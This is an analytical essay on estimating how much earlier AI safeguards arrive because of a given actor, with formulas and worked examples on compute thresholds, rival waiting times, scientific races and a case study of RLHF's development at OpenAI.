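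*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Without that order, a state legislator looking for a threshold to copy might well have used the European one. SB 53 could then have become law on the same day but covered more models, and an estimate of lead time would not show the difference.

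The weakness of a fixed threshold was publicly known. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms were reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so a threshold might track risk less well over time. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that developers now rely heavily on methods the rules often fail to count, such as training on synthetic data.

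In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations across all stages of training. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited this in *backslashN's Shortform* and thought it was really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Someone replied that Anthropic's largest models may still be above 10^26. If so, SB 53 covers those models but not the ones that advanced the frontier with less computation.

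How long an early flaw lasts depends on who can correct it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, so correcting the scope now takes a new law. In Europe, regulators can designate smaller models directly. The European Commission also put a computation threshold for general-purpose models into guidelines. *Lineage Entries*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, notes that guidelines are far easier to change than legislation, but adds that a threshold may simply reward developers for staying just below it.

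Three years is too short a record to call the American threshold locked in, and people are already discussing alternatives. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. But the 10^26 figure has already lasted longer than the order that introduced it. Crediting the order only for the months it was in force leaves out this effect, which may be its most lasting and may also be a bad one.

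Early versions of a safeguard can also help later ones. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Companies that voluntarily published safety plans probably made it easier for legislators to require them from everyone. That influence may spread further, since Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The layout of the first model cards could have similarly influenced later ones.

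### Combining delay with the chance of never

The earlier sum, with its 10% chance that nobody else would have introduced the safeguard, is one case of a general formula. Choose a horizon H, the period over which the benefits count. Let p be the probability that nobody else would have introduced the safeguard within that period, and let L be the lead time if somebody would have. Then:

Expected time gained = p·H + (1 − p)·E[min(L, H)]

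The first term covers the case in which the world would have gone without the safeguard for the whole horizon, so the actor gains all of H. The second term covers ordinary delay. E is the probability-weighted average over the possible lead times, and min(L, H) caps each one at the horizon.

Take a 20% chance of never, a horizon of 60 months and a six-month lead otherwise:

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 6 = 12 + 4.8 = 16.8 months

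Twelve of the 16.8 months come from the chance of never, although a six-month delay is four times as likely.

The table shows the expected months gained for other values, with the lead time fixed at six months.

| Chance of never | 12-month horizon | 60-month horizon | 120-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 11.4 | 17.4 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 16.8 | 28.8 |
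| 40% | 8.4 | 27.6 | 51.6 |

With a 60-month horizon, the chance that a safeguard would never have come, p, contributes more to the answer than delay does once p exceeds about 9%. An investigator should then take more care in estimating p than the exact lead. Moving the lead from five months to seven adds 1.6 months to the answer, whereas moving p from 15% to 25% adds 5.4 months. With a 12-month horizon, p has to exceed a third to contribute more than delay.

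"Never" here means only "not within the horizon". Even if Christiano is right that RLHF was going to happen sooner or later, p could still be above zero over five years. The value of p should usually fall as the horizon grows, because other people have more time to act, so comparing values across a row of the table exaggerates the effect of a longer horizon.

The formula also assumes that the safeguard stays useful until the horizon ends. If new technology will make it obsolete in two years, H is 24 months and the gain drops to 9.6 months. If developers would retire the safeguard two years after introducing it, regardless of when they introduced it, only the 0.2 chance that it would never have come counts, and the gain is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 months.

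The same arithmetic applies when a safeguard would have come in another form. Suppose a rival's version was certain to arrive six months later but would have prevented 80 harms a month instead of 100, and whichever version came first would remain the standard for five years. The actor's credit is 6 × 100 + 54 × 20 = 1,680 harms prevented, or 16.8 months at 100 harms a month. The credit would be the same if the rival's version were equally effective but had a one-in-five chance of never arriving, because the expected loss is the same in both cases.

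The rival's version could also have been better. If it would have prevented 120 harms a month, the credit is 600 − 54 × 20 = −480, and the world would have been better off waiting. If users could switch to the better version after a year, they would miss its extra benefit for only six months, and the credit would be 600 − 6 × 20 = 480. An actor who is first with a flawed standard can protect much of the value of being early by making the standard easy to replace.

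*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines contingency as the fraction of a feature's expected duration that is due to a particular event. For the safeguard with a 20% chance of never arriving without the actor, contingency is the 16.8 months gained divided by the 60 months it lasts, or 28%. It would be 10% if the six-month lead were certain, and 100% if the safeguard would never have come without the actor. Multiplying contingency by persistence (60 months) and significance (100 harms a month) gives 1,680 again.

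In their framework, significance is the average value during the extra time only, so if the benefit changes over the five years, it matters when the extra months fall. The months gained from an ordinary delay all come at the start, while those gained from the chance that the safeguard would never have come are spread over the whole period. Suppose AI use grows, so that the safeguard prevents 100 harms a month in the first year and the monthly number doubles every year after that. Over five years it prevents 37,200 harms. The chance of never then contributes 0.2 × 37,200 = 7,440 prevented harms, and the six-month delay contributes 0.8 × 600 = 480. The chance of never accounts for 94% of the credit, up from 71% when the benefit was constant.

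## How to estimate how much later a safeguard would have arrived

The formula for expected time gained needs the chance that nobody else would have introduced the safeguard, and the delay if somebody would have. Both depend on who else was working on it and how far they had got. An investigator can often learn a good deal about these rivals. One reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the stage and what to remove. "First use in a product, with company A's project removed but its staff still employed" is precise enough to date, and "without company A" is not.
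2. List everyone who was already working on the safeguard, or on a substitute that would have done the same job. Include teams that later gave up.
3. Date the next independent arrival at the same stage.
4. Correct for influence. If the actor's work sped a rival up, slowed it down or made it stop, move that rival's date accordingly.
5. Report a range, and state the assumption behind each end of it.

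In an invented case, company A releases a filter in January that stops its chatbot from revealing personal data. Company B releases a similar filter in September. B had started before January, but its engineers used A's published code and think this saved them four months. Company C had planned to release its own filter in July, but drops the project in February and licenses A's.

The observed gap between A and B is eight months. Without A's code, B would have finished the following January, so A's lead over B is 12 months. Its lead over C would be only six months if C had kept to its plan. If C had an even chance of doing so and would otherwise have failed, the expected lead is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 months. The investigator should report six to 12 months, with nine as the best guess. The observed gap is close to nine only because it leaves out two adjustments that nearly cancel. Accounting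 for B's use of A's code adds four months, and accounting for the chance that C would have finished first subtracts three.

### Why the gap between first and second misleads

Copying makes the observed gap between the first and second versions too short, because the second might have come later without the first. Besides providing code to copy, the first developer's launch may show the second developer's managers that customers want a filter, or give its engineers confidence that one can work. The gap is too long if a rival who would have released the next version stopped work after the first launch, leaving someone slower to come second.

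Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have left unusually good records of both effects. Journals require them to upload a finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which one team had already uploaded its structure when another team's version of the same or a very similar protein became public. The beaten team can't have copied the published structure, because it had already finished its own.

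On average, the losing team's structure came out 0.36 years (about four months) after the winner's. It would probably have come out at about the same time without the winner, so the winner made a structure available about four months earlier than it otherwise would have been.

The gap was much longer for teams that lost earlier, after collecting their X-ray data but before uploading a structure. Those that carried on published 2.13 years after the winner, and their projects took about 1.4 years longer than those of teams beaten after uploading. Since they could no longer be first with the shape, they put more structures into each paper and wrote more about what the proteins do. They also more often used a technique that builds a new structure from a similar one already in the archive, which suggests the winner's result helped them.

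If the whole 1.4-year delay was a reaction to losing, these teams would otherwise have published about nine months after the winner instead of 26. But slow teams are more likely to lose early, so some of the delay would probably have happened anyway. Without the winner's structure to build on, they might have needed even longer. So even with records this good, the lead time in these cases could be anywhere from nine months to more than two years. The data also leave out teams that gave up before uploading.

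The four-month average covers only races in which the losing team uploaded before the winner's release. The archive publishes everything within a year of upload, so no gap in this group can be longer than a year. Hill and Stein also dropped ties and gaps of less than two weeks, which raises the average. Most importantly, only about 5% of projects were in such a race. Four months is therefore typical when a rival has nearly finished, but it doesn't show how long the world would have waited for the other 95%.

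The investigator has to compare the same stage for every team, as one of the races shows. Groups at the University of California, Irvine and Leiden University were working on the same protein complex.

| Stage | Irvine | Leiden | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected the data | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 | Leiden, by seven months |
| Uploaded the structure | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 | Irvine, by one week |
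| Structure became public | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 | Irvine, by two months |

Irvine's lead at publication was two months, but someone who compared Irvine's publication date with Leiden's start date would conclude that there was no lead.

Citations are poor evidence of copying. A third of the beaten teams cite the winner's paper, although none of them had seen the winner's structure before uploading their own. The Leiden team cited Irvine's paper because it came out while their own was under review. An investigator needs evidence from before the first release, such as dated code or internal plans.

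Rivals can also change each other's speed without copying anything. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, reports that Hill and Stein found that scientists working on the most competitive proteins uploaded their results two months faster than those working on lower-priority ones, but did lower-quality work. If competition caused the difference, removing the winner could slow the others down. The safeguard would then have arrived later than the gap between the winner and the runner-up suggests, though it might also have been better.

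Patents offer partial evidence of how many people stop when they learn that someone has beaten them. Clancy's research review *How common is independent discovery?* reports that the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them, and later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%. That is only the effect of finding out somewhat sooner, so the total number who stop could be much larger.

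If a safeguard came out 30 months ago and nobody has independently produced another, the gap between the first version and the next is at least 30 months. The lead time, meaning how much later the safeguard would have arrived without the first version, could still be much shorter. Once everyone can use the first version, rivals have little reason to build their own, so a rival who would otherwise have finished three months later may have stopped working on it.

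The clearest evidence comes from discoveries that nobody else knew about. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes an example that the sociologist Robert Merton used in 1961. Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists later made the same ones. Because they didn't know about his work, they couldn't copy it and had no reason to stop their own. If a company privately uses a safeguard for a year before a rival publishes the same one, the rival's publication date is similarly good evidence of when the safeguard would have arrived without the company.

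Wars have similarly cut whole scientific communities off from each other's work. Clancy reports that after the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to scientists on the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides increasingly worked on different topics. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied in depth. These cases show that an idea can stay undiscovered for decades in a community of capable people. But they involve losing access to an entire community's work, including all the earlier steps that lead to a result, so they probably exaggerate the delay from removing one actor.

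### Waiting times with several rivals

Often an investigator knows who the rivals were but not how close they had come. A simple model turns a guess about each rival's chances into an expected wait. Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of producing the safeguard in any year, however long it has already been trying. The chance that it still hasn't succeeded after t years is 0.6^t, and the average wait is the area under that curve:

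1 ÷ (−ln 0.6) = 1.96 years, or about 23 months

Dividing one year by 40% would give 30 months, which is too long because the calculation assumes the rival can succeed only at the end of each year.

With three such rivals, the wait lasts longer than t years only if all three fail throughout that time. The chance of that is 0.6^(3t), and the average wait is about eight months, a third as long as with one rival.

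| Independent rivals | Average wait | Median wait | Middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 months | 16 months | 2 to 54 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months | 1 to 27 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months | 1 to 18 months |

The last column is a good reason to report a range. Even if the investigator knows each rival's chances exactly, the wait with three rivals could easily be one month or 18 months. The chances are usually uncertain too. If three rivals each have a 20% chance per year, the average wait is 18 months, and if they each have a 60% chance, it is four months.

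These figures assume that the rivals would have been working on the safeguard without the actor. Suppose instead that two of the three started only because they had read the actor's early paper. Removing the actor then removes them as well, leaving one rival and a wait of 23 months. If d is the probability that those two depended on the actor in this way, then:

Expected wait = (1 − d) × 7.8 + d × 23.5

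| Chance that two of the three rivals depended on the actor | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months |
| 25% | 12 months |
| 50% | 16 months |
| 75% | 20 months |
| 100% | 23 months |

If the third rival also depended on the actor, the model has no independent rivals left, and the estimate depends on the chance that the safeguard would never have arrived. The chance of it not arriving within five years is only 0.05% with three independent rivals, but rises to about 8% with one (0.6^5).

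If the investigator removes the actor's whole organisation from the scenario, and its staff would have formed a fourth team elsewhere, the estimated delay falls from eight months to six.

The model's weakest assumption is that a rival's chances of finishing never change. A team nine months into a one-year project should finish in about three months, while a team that started yesterday will need the whole year. An investigator who has evidence of how far each rival had got should use it instead of the model.

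An estimate of the yearly chance of success can also be too high if it counts only teams that succeeded. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that we usually know which scientists made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Suppose ten teams each work for two years and one succeeds. One success in 20 team-years is about a 5% chance a year for each team, so the other nine would take about 27 months on average to produce the next success. Someone who knew of only the winner and two other teams, and gave each of those two a 40% chance a year, would estimate 12 months.

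Merton also warned funders against supporting only one team to avoid duplication, because a discovery may become "anything but inevitable" when fewer people are working on it. A funder that backs one team and turns down its rivals lengthens that team's lead, but part of the extra lead comes from delaying the rivals, which doesn't get the safeguard to the public any sooner. The right way to estimate the funder's own credit is to compare what happened with what all the teams would have done under a different set of grants.

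### How common rivals are

Research on simultaneous discovery can supply a starting value for the yearly chance. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Critics objected that the list was imprecise about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website.

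In 1961 Merton went further, proposing from 264 cases that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple one, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. He may be right, but as Clancy says, such lists prove only that simultaneous discovery is possible. They can't show how common it is, because nobody drew up a matching list of discoveries that had no rival. They also over-represent close finishes. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts how Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours, and that narrow margin is a large part of why people still tell the story.

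Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, proposed using simultaneous discoveries as a research tool and used an algorithm to find 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors often cite together inside the same brackets. The papers in a pair tend to have similar wording and close dates, and many appeared back to back in the same journal issue. Each paper needed at least five citations, so the method misses rivals who published so late that hardly anyone cited them. It also misses those who gave up. The method is useful for comparing what happens to two versions of one idea, but the gaps between paired papers will be shorter than typical lead times.

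Surveys help estimate how often researchers are beaten to a result. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. Clancy reports that 63% said yes, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Assuming that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, Clancy estimates that about 2.5% of projects are beaten to publication. Hill and Stein's work on proteins gives a similar figure. Formal disputes between US patent applicants claiming the same invention are far rarer, at about 0.02% of successful applications.

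Clancy then asks how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if the person who had it dropped it. If other people have a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. In the waiting-time model, that means an average wait of roughly 33 to 50 years. This estimate is for an idea picked at random, and it is much longer than the eight-month wait when there are three strong rivals.

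Important ideas attract more people. In one dataset of Hill and Stein's, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes that the idea in an important paper might have a 10% chance each year of being found by someone else, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years and an average wait of about nine and a half years. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand. Christiano's argument that valuable safeguards attract other builders therefore applies only when people can see the value in advance.

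Estimating the delay from averages can be badly misleading. If every discovery attracted rivals at the same steady rate, the number of independent discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, which has few extreme cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this on four collections of discoveries, including Merton's list of 264, a historical list of 1,434, and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. In all four, some discoveries had far more discoverers than the Poisson model allows. Li and colleagues take this to mean that discoveries are not independent events, but a mixture of topics with many researchers and topics with few would produce the same pattern even if rivals never influenced each other.

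An average rate is a poor guide to a single case. Suppose the average chance of rediscovery is 2.5% a year. If every idea has that chance, 60% will still not have been rediscovered after 20 years. If instead many people are pursuing one idea in ten, and those ideas have a 25% chance a year while the rest have none, the average is the same but 90% will not have been rediscovered. The ideas many people are pursuing will take about three and a half years on average. The investigator's main job is to work out which group the safeguard belongs to.

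Li and colleagues' fourth collection comes from a search of 40 million articles. It treats papers as versions of one breakthrough if later authors cite them instead of the same earlier paper, as happened with Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's separate reworkings of a result by Kurt Gödel. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) warns that the citation index used for this fails when one of the papers cites the other. In Hill and Stein's races, fewer than 14% of beaten papers cited the winner when the gap was under a month, compared with 64% when it was over eight months. So the index probably misses many of the longest gaps, which matter most for lead time.

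Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but add that funding and collaboration shape how and when they happen. Lead time concerns only the timing, which a count of discoverers doesn't measure.

Interviews with insiders can provide some of the missing evidence, but insiders may overestimate the competition. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them to publication after they had finished a project. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure for comparable projects in the archive was about 8%. Only 9% of the scientists they contacted replied, and those most worried about being beaten may have been more likely to respond. Even so, a developer may sincerely remember close rivals who did not exist. Developers who want credit also have an incentive to forget real rivals, which would bias their accounts in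 the opposite direction.

### When something else sets the date

A finished safeguard may have to wait for something else before anyone can use it. Suppose an actor publishes a technique a year before a rival would have, but it works only with better models, which arrive ten months after the actor's paper. The actor's version reaches products in month 10, and the rival's would have reached them in month 12. Publishing a year earlier therefore brought the safeguard to products only two months earlier.

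If B is the date on which the bottleneck clears, and T1 and T0 are the actual and counterfactual dates of the paper, then:

Time gained in products = max(T0, B) − max(T1, B)

Here the gain is 12 − 10 = 2 months. If the better models had arrived in month four, it would have been eight months, and if they had arrived after month 12, zero. When the date of the bottleneck is uncertain, the investigator should average the gains rather than the dates. If months four, ten and 16 are equally likely, the average gain is (8 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 3.3 months, whereas using the average date, month ten, would give two months.

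Some bottlenecks clear only at intervals. If a legislature considers bills once a year, having a proposal ready two months sooner gains either nothing or a full year. Usually the proposal would have been ready for the same session anyway, but one time in six it catches a session it would have missed, so the average gain is still two months.

When resources are scarce, speeding up one actor's safeguard can also delay someone else's. Fawad, Ryalen and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical Treatment Accelerations*, modelled what would happen if elderly Norwegians with kidney failure received transplants sooner. Shortening everyone's wait in the model improved survival in the group. But donated organs are scarce, so giving one patient an earlier transplant delays another's unless more people donate. Similarly, a company that gets its safeguard early by hiring the few engineers who know how to build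 it may delay the same safeguard at other companies. Counting only the time that company gained would then overstate the benefit to the public.

Attention can be a bottleneck too. Merton notes that scientists have often ignored a published discovery until somebody made it again. He thinks several independent versions make other scientists more likely to notice and use the result. The second actor to publish an idea can therefore have a lead time for its use, even though it has none for its publication.

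### From a group of cases to a single one

An investigator with data on many safeguards might hope to avoid studying each one's rivals. The investigator could compare arrival dates for safeguards that had some kind of support, such as a grant, with dates for those that had none, and read off the time gained. Medical statisticians do something similar with a number called the acceleration factor, which measures how much a treatment speeds up or slows down an event such as death or relapse. In symbols:

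S_a(t) = S_0(θt)

S_a(t) is the share of supported safeguards that have not arrived by time t, S_0 is the same share for unsupported safeguards, and θ is the acceleration factor. If half of the supported safeguards have arrived by month 12 and half of the unsupported ones by month 18, the factor at the median is 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5.

*Formalizing the causal interpretation in accelerated failure time models with unmeasured heterogeneity* (Brathovde, Putter and colleagues, 2024) proves that this factor measures a causal effect on the group, even when its members differ in unrecorded ways, provided that nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the treatment and when the event happens. But the factor compares the whole set of treated dates with the whole set of untreated dates. Nobody sees both dates for the same case, so the data can't show which untreated date belongs with which treated one.

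Take four invented safeguards that had support and arrived after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. A well-matched group without support arrived after 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. At least two histories fit these dates:

| Safeguard | Arrival with support | Arrival without it, if all gain equally | Arrival without it, if only one gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | month 6 | month 12 | month 30 |
| Q | month 12 | month 18 | month 12 |
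| R | month 18 | month 24 | month 18 |
| S | month 24 | month 30 | month 24 |

The average gain is six months in both histories. In one, P and each of the others have a lead time of six months. In the other, P's lead time is 24 months and the others have none. Studying more safeguards of the same kind would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it wouldn't show which history is true.

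Brathovde and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a stomach cancer trial with 135 patients. The treatment seemed to work better over time, but the analysis had combined patients on two different drugs, and a mixture of two constant effects, one weak and one strong, would explain the pattern quite well. With so few patients, it was also possible that the treatment had the same constant effect on everyone.

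To estimate the lead time of a single safeguard from the result for the group, the investigator has to add an assumption. The simplest is that support speeds up every safeguard by the same factor. With a factor of 1.5, a safeguard that arrived after 12 months would otherwise have taken 18, so its lead time is six months. This result depends on the starting date, and a safeguard may not have a clear one, unlike a patient who joins a trial on a known day. If the investigator counts from the first informal suggestion of the idea, two years earlier, the safeguard took 36 months and would otherwise have taken 54. The same factor then gives a lead time of 18 months.

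The requirement that nothing unmeasured affects both support and timing is also harder to meet for safeguards than for patients. Fawad and colleagues had detailed health records for 251 people, but still had to assume they had missed nothing that affected both who received a transplant and who survived. Funders of safeguards often prefer ideas that already look close to working. Those ideas would have arrived sooner even without a grant, so comparing them with unfunded ideas exaggerates the time gained. If a funder looks for neglected ideas instead, the comparison understates the time gained. An investigator who does not know how the funder chose cannot be sure whether the estimate is too high or too low.

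## Training assistants with human feedback: how much earlier did it come?

RLHF is a good case for trying out these methods because its developers published at almost every stage, and one of them later publicly argued about what would have happened without his work. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in June 2017 that the technique worked, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In between, other groups built similar systems, and some trained useful models without reinforcement learning.

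### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The team used these choices to train the model that predicts human judgements, known as the reward model. If the reward model gives the clips total scores of R1 and R2, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is:

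P = e^R1 ÷ (e^R1 + e^R2)

If clip 1's predicted reward is one point higher than clip 2's, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. Using about an hour of human time, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

The idea was already old. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, three of them from 2016, and say they follow the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's group did in 2012. Akrour's agents had only four ways to move, or worked in very small environments, and programmers chose by hand which features the reward could depend on. The 2017 team's contribution was making the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs, while the 2017 team used short clips, which let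 it collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore have lead time only for the demonstration and what came after it, not for the idea.

Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that his colleague Alec Radford helped him try the technique on a language model in mid-2017. The model was an LSTM, a network design that transformers soon replaced, and the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had meant to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to have people judging with AI help by the end of that year. He says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. The language version's release date fits that estimate. June 2017 to May 2018 is 11 months, and 2.5 times that is 27 or 28 months, which gives September 2019, when the language version came out. If a rival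 says it would have had its own version in six months, an investigator should consider allowing 15.

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, believed in language models more than Christiano did and built a larger team to work on them in 2018. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported that team's first result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, and asked people to pick the best of four texts. After 5,000 such choices, the model could continue a story in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries took 60,000 choices, and the results were worse. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, possibly because raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

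The 2019 team also had to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happened to score well. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward used in training = reward model's score − β × log(π ÷ ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained would write a given answer, ρ is the probability that the original model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer the original model would almost never write needs a very high score to be worth giving.

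In 2020 the team improved the summaries until, in Christiano's words, the result "seemed to be production-ready". Ryan Lowe then led the effort to use it in products. In January 2022 OpenAI gave software developers access to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. It released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November that year.

It is hard to say when RLHF first reached a product. According to a list of training methods that OpenAI published later, text-davinci-002, a model it sold in 2022, was trained by a simpler method, imitating those of its own answers that people had rated highest. Only text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, used reinforcement learning against a reward model. So OpenAI's customers may have waited until November 2022 for a model trained with RLHF in the strict sense, although the company had been selling models trained on human ratings for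 months.

### Who else was close

In September 2019, the same month as the OpenAI result, Böhm, Gao and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University and a university in Darmstadt described nearly the same technique in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, then used it to train summary-writing systems with reinforcement learning. People rated the resulting summaries above those of the best existing systems. The reward model that worked best used the same preference formula as the 2017 paper.

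Ziegler and colleagues call this "concurrent work". In their discussion of related research, Böhm and colleagues trace learning from human feedback to papers on machine translation and to their own group's earlier work on summaries, and don't mention the 2017 paper. They may still have read it, but they seem to have had another way of arriving at the same idea. Their experiment was much smaller than OpenAI's, though, and trained a model to summarise news rather than steering a general language model.

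Two months earlier, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT had tried something similar in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained chatbots on signs that people were enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful replies and long chats, because they thought asking people to press a rating button would not scale. They knew the 2017 paper, so their work is not fully independent. But OpenAI also drew on Jaques's work for the penalty it used to keep its models from drifting. MIT would still have had that penalty without OpenAI's team, and OpenAI might have taken longer if Jaques had not done her work.

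None of these university groups had a model as large as GPT-3. Among the organisations that could train or obtain large models, the main comparisons are these:

| System | Date | Training method | Link to OpenAI's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (Google) | September 2021 | Imitating correct answers to existing language tasks, reworded as instructions | Separate team |
| T0 (BigScience, an open research project) | October 2021 | Much the same as FLAN | Separate team |
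| Anthropic's first assistant paper | December 2021 | Prompts, imitation and models of human preferences | Founders came from OpenAI |
| LaMDA (Google) | January 2022 | Imitation, plus a filter trained on human ratings | Separate team |
| Anthropic's second assistant paper | April 2022 | RLHF | Founders came from OpenAI |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | RLHF, with written rules for the raters | Irving had moved to DeepMind |

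The dates are those of the papers. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) named ChatGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as the applications that had made RLHF famous. All three systems come from one small circle of researchers, so they count as one independent arrival. The bibliography of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) lists Dario Amodei as an author of the 2017 paper, a 2018 follow-up on Atari games and the 2020 paper on summaries. He then co-founded Anthropic with Tom Brown, another author of the 2017 paper. Half of that paper's authors were from DeepMind.

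### Would another team have built it?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, credited ChatGPT's success mostly to RLHF. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he pointed out that no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT appeared. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

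His test is hard for anyone to pass, however, because the method had been public since 2017 and Ziegler and colleagues released code in 2019. A lab that built a pipeline in 2021 would have looked like a copier even if it could have built one independently. Few organisations had a model big enough to make the effort worthwhile. Google did, and it built LaMDA with human ratings but without reinforcement learning, then kept it from the general public until the chatbot Bard launched in March 2023. Google seems to have been held back more by reluctance to release a chatbot than by inability to train one.

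Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good" in any case. Schulman worked on reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The papers lend some support to Christiano's answer. The 2017 robots learned with an algorithm called TRPO and the 2019 language model with its successor, PPO. Schulman was the lead author of both algorithms, so he had little need to learn reinforcement learning from Christiano's team.

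Habryka was unimpressed. Evidence from a team outside Christiano's influence would count for more. He thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, because he thinks Schulman wants to make useful things.

Much of this disagreement is about how much to imagine removing from history. Schulman provides good evidence that ChatGPT would still have been made without Christiano, or without the whole RLHF project, as long as OpenAI kept its other staff. His evidence doesn't help estimate what would have happened without OpenAI, or if nobody who worried about AI safety had worked on language models. Habryka's evidence addresses that larger removal, and I think he has the stronger argument there.

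Habryka also remembered an earlier exchange, though he said he might have the details wrong. In it, Christiano doubted that RLHF would matter much commercially, because if it did, more people focused on capabilities would be working on it. According to Habryka, RLHF did turn out to matter. If he is right, few of those people were working on it because they had missed its value, and the people who did see its value may have made it arrive much earlier. Christiano's own history supports this for the early years. He says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements.

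### Was supervised training good enough?

Without RLHF, developers would have relied on supervised training, in which people write or select good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it this way on good conversations. He thinks it mattered more that anyone could easily talk to it and that the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. OpenAI had been selling instruction-following models to developers for most of 2022 without causing similar excitement, which supports his view. Habryka thinks RLHF can train a model for many more kinds of goals, and that keeping a chatbot from saying controversial things would have been much harder with written examples.

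FLAN and T0 came out before InstructGPT, but they were poor substitutes for it. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the kinds of data used for FLAN and T0, its raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting models' nearly four times out of five. The raters worked for OpenAI and the requests came from its customers, so the test favoured InstructGPT. Still, those customers mostly wanted help with open-ended writing, whereas FLAN and T0 had learned largely from tasks with short, correct answers. Supervised training on good conversations would have been a better substitute.

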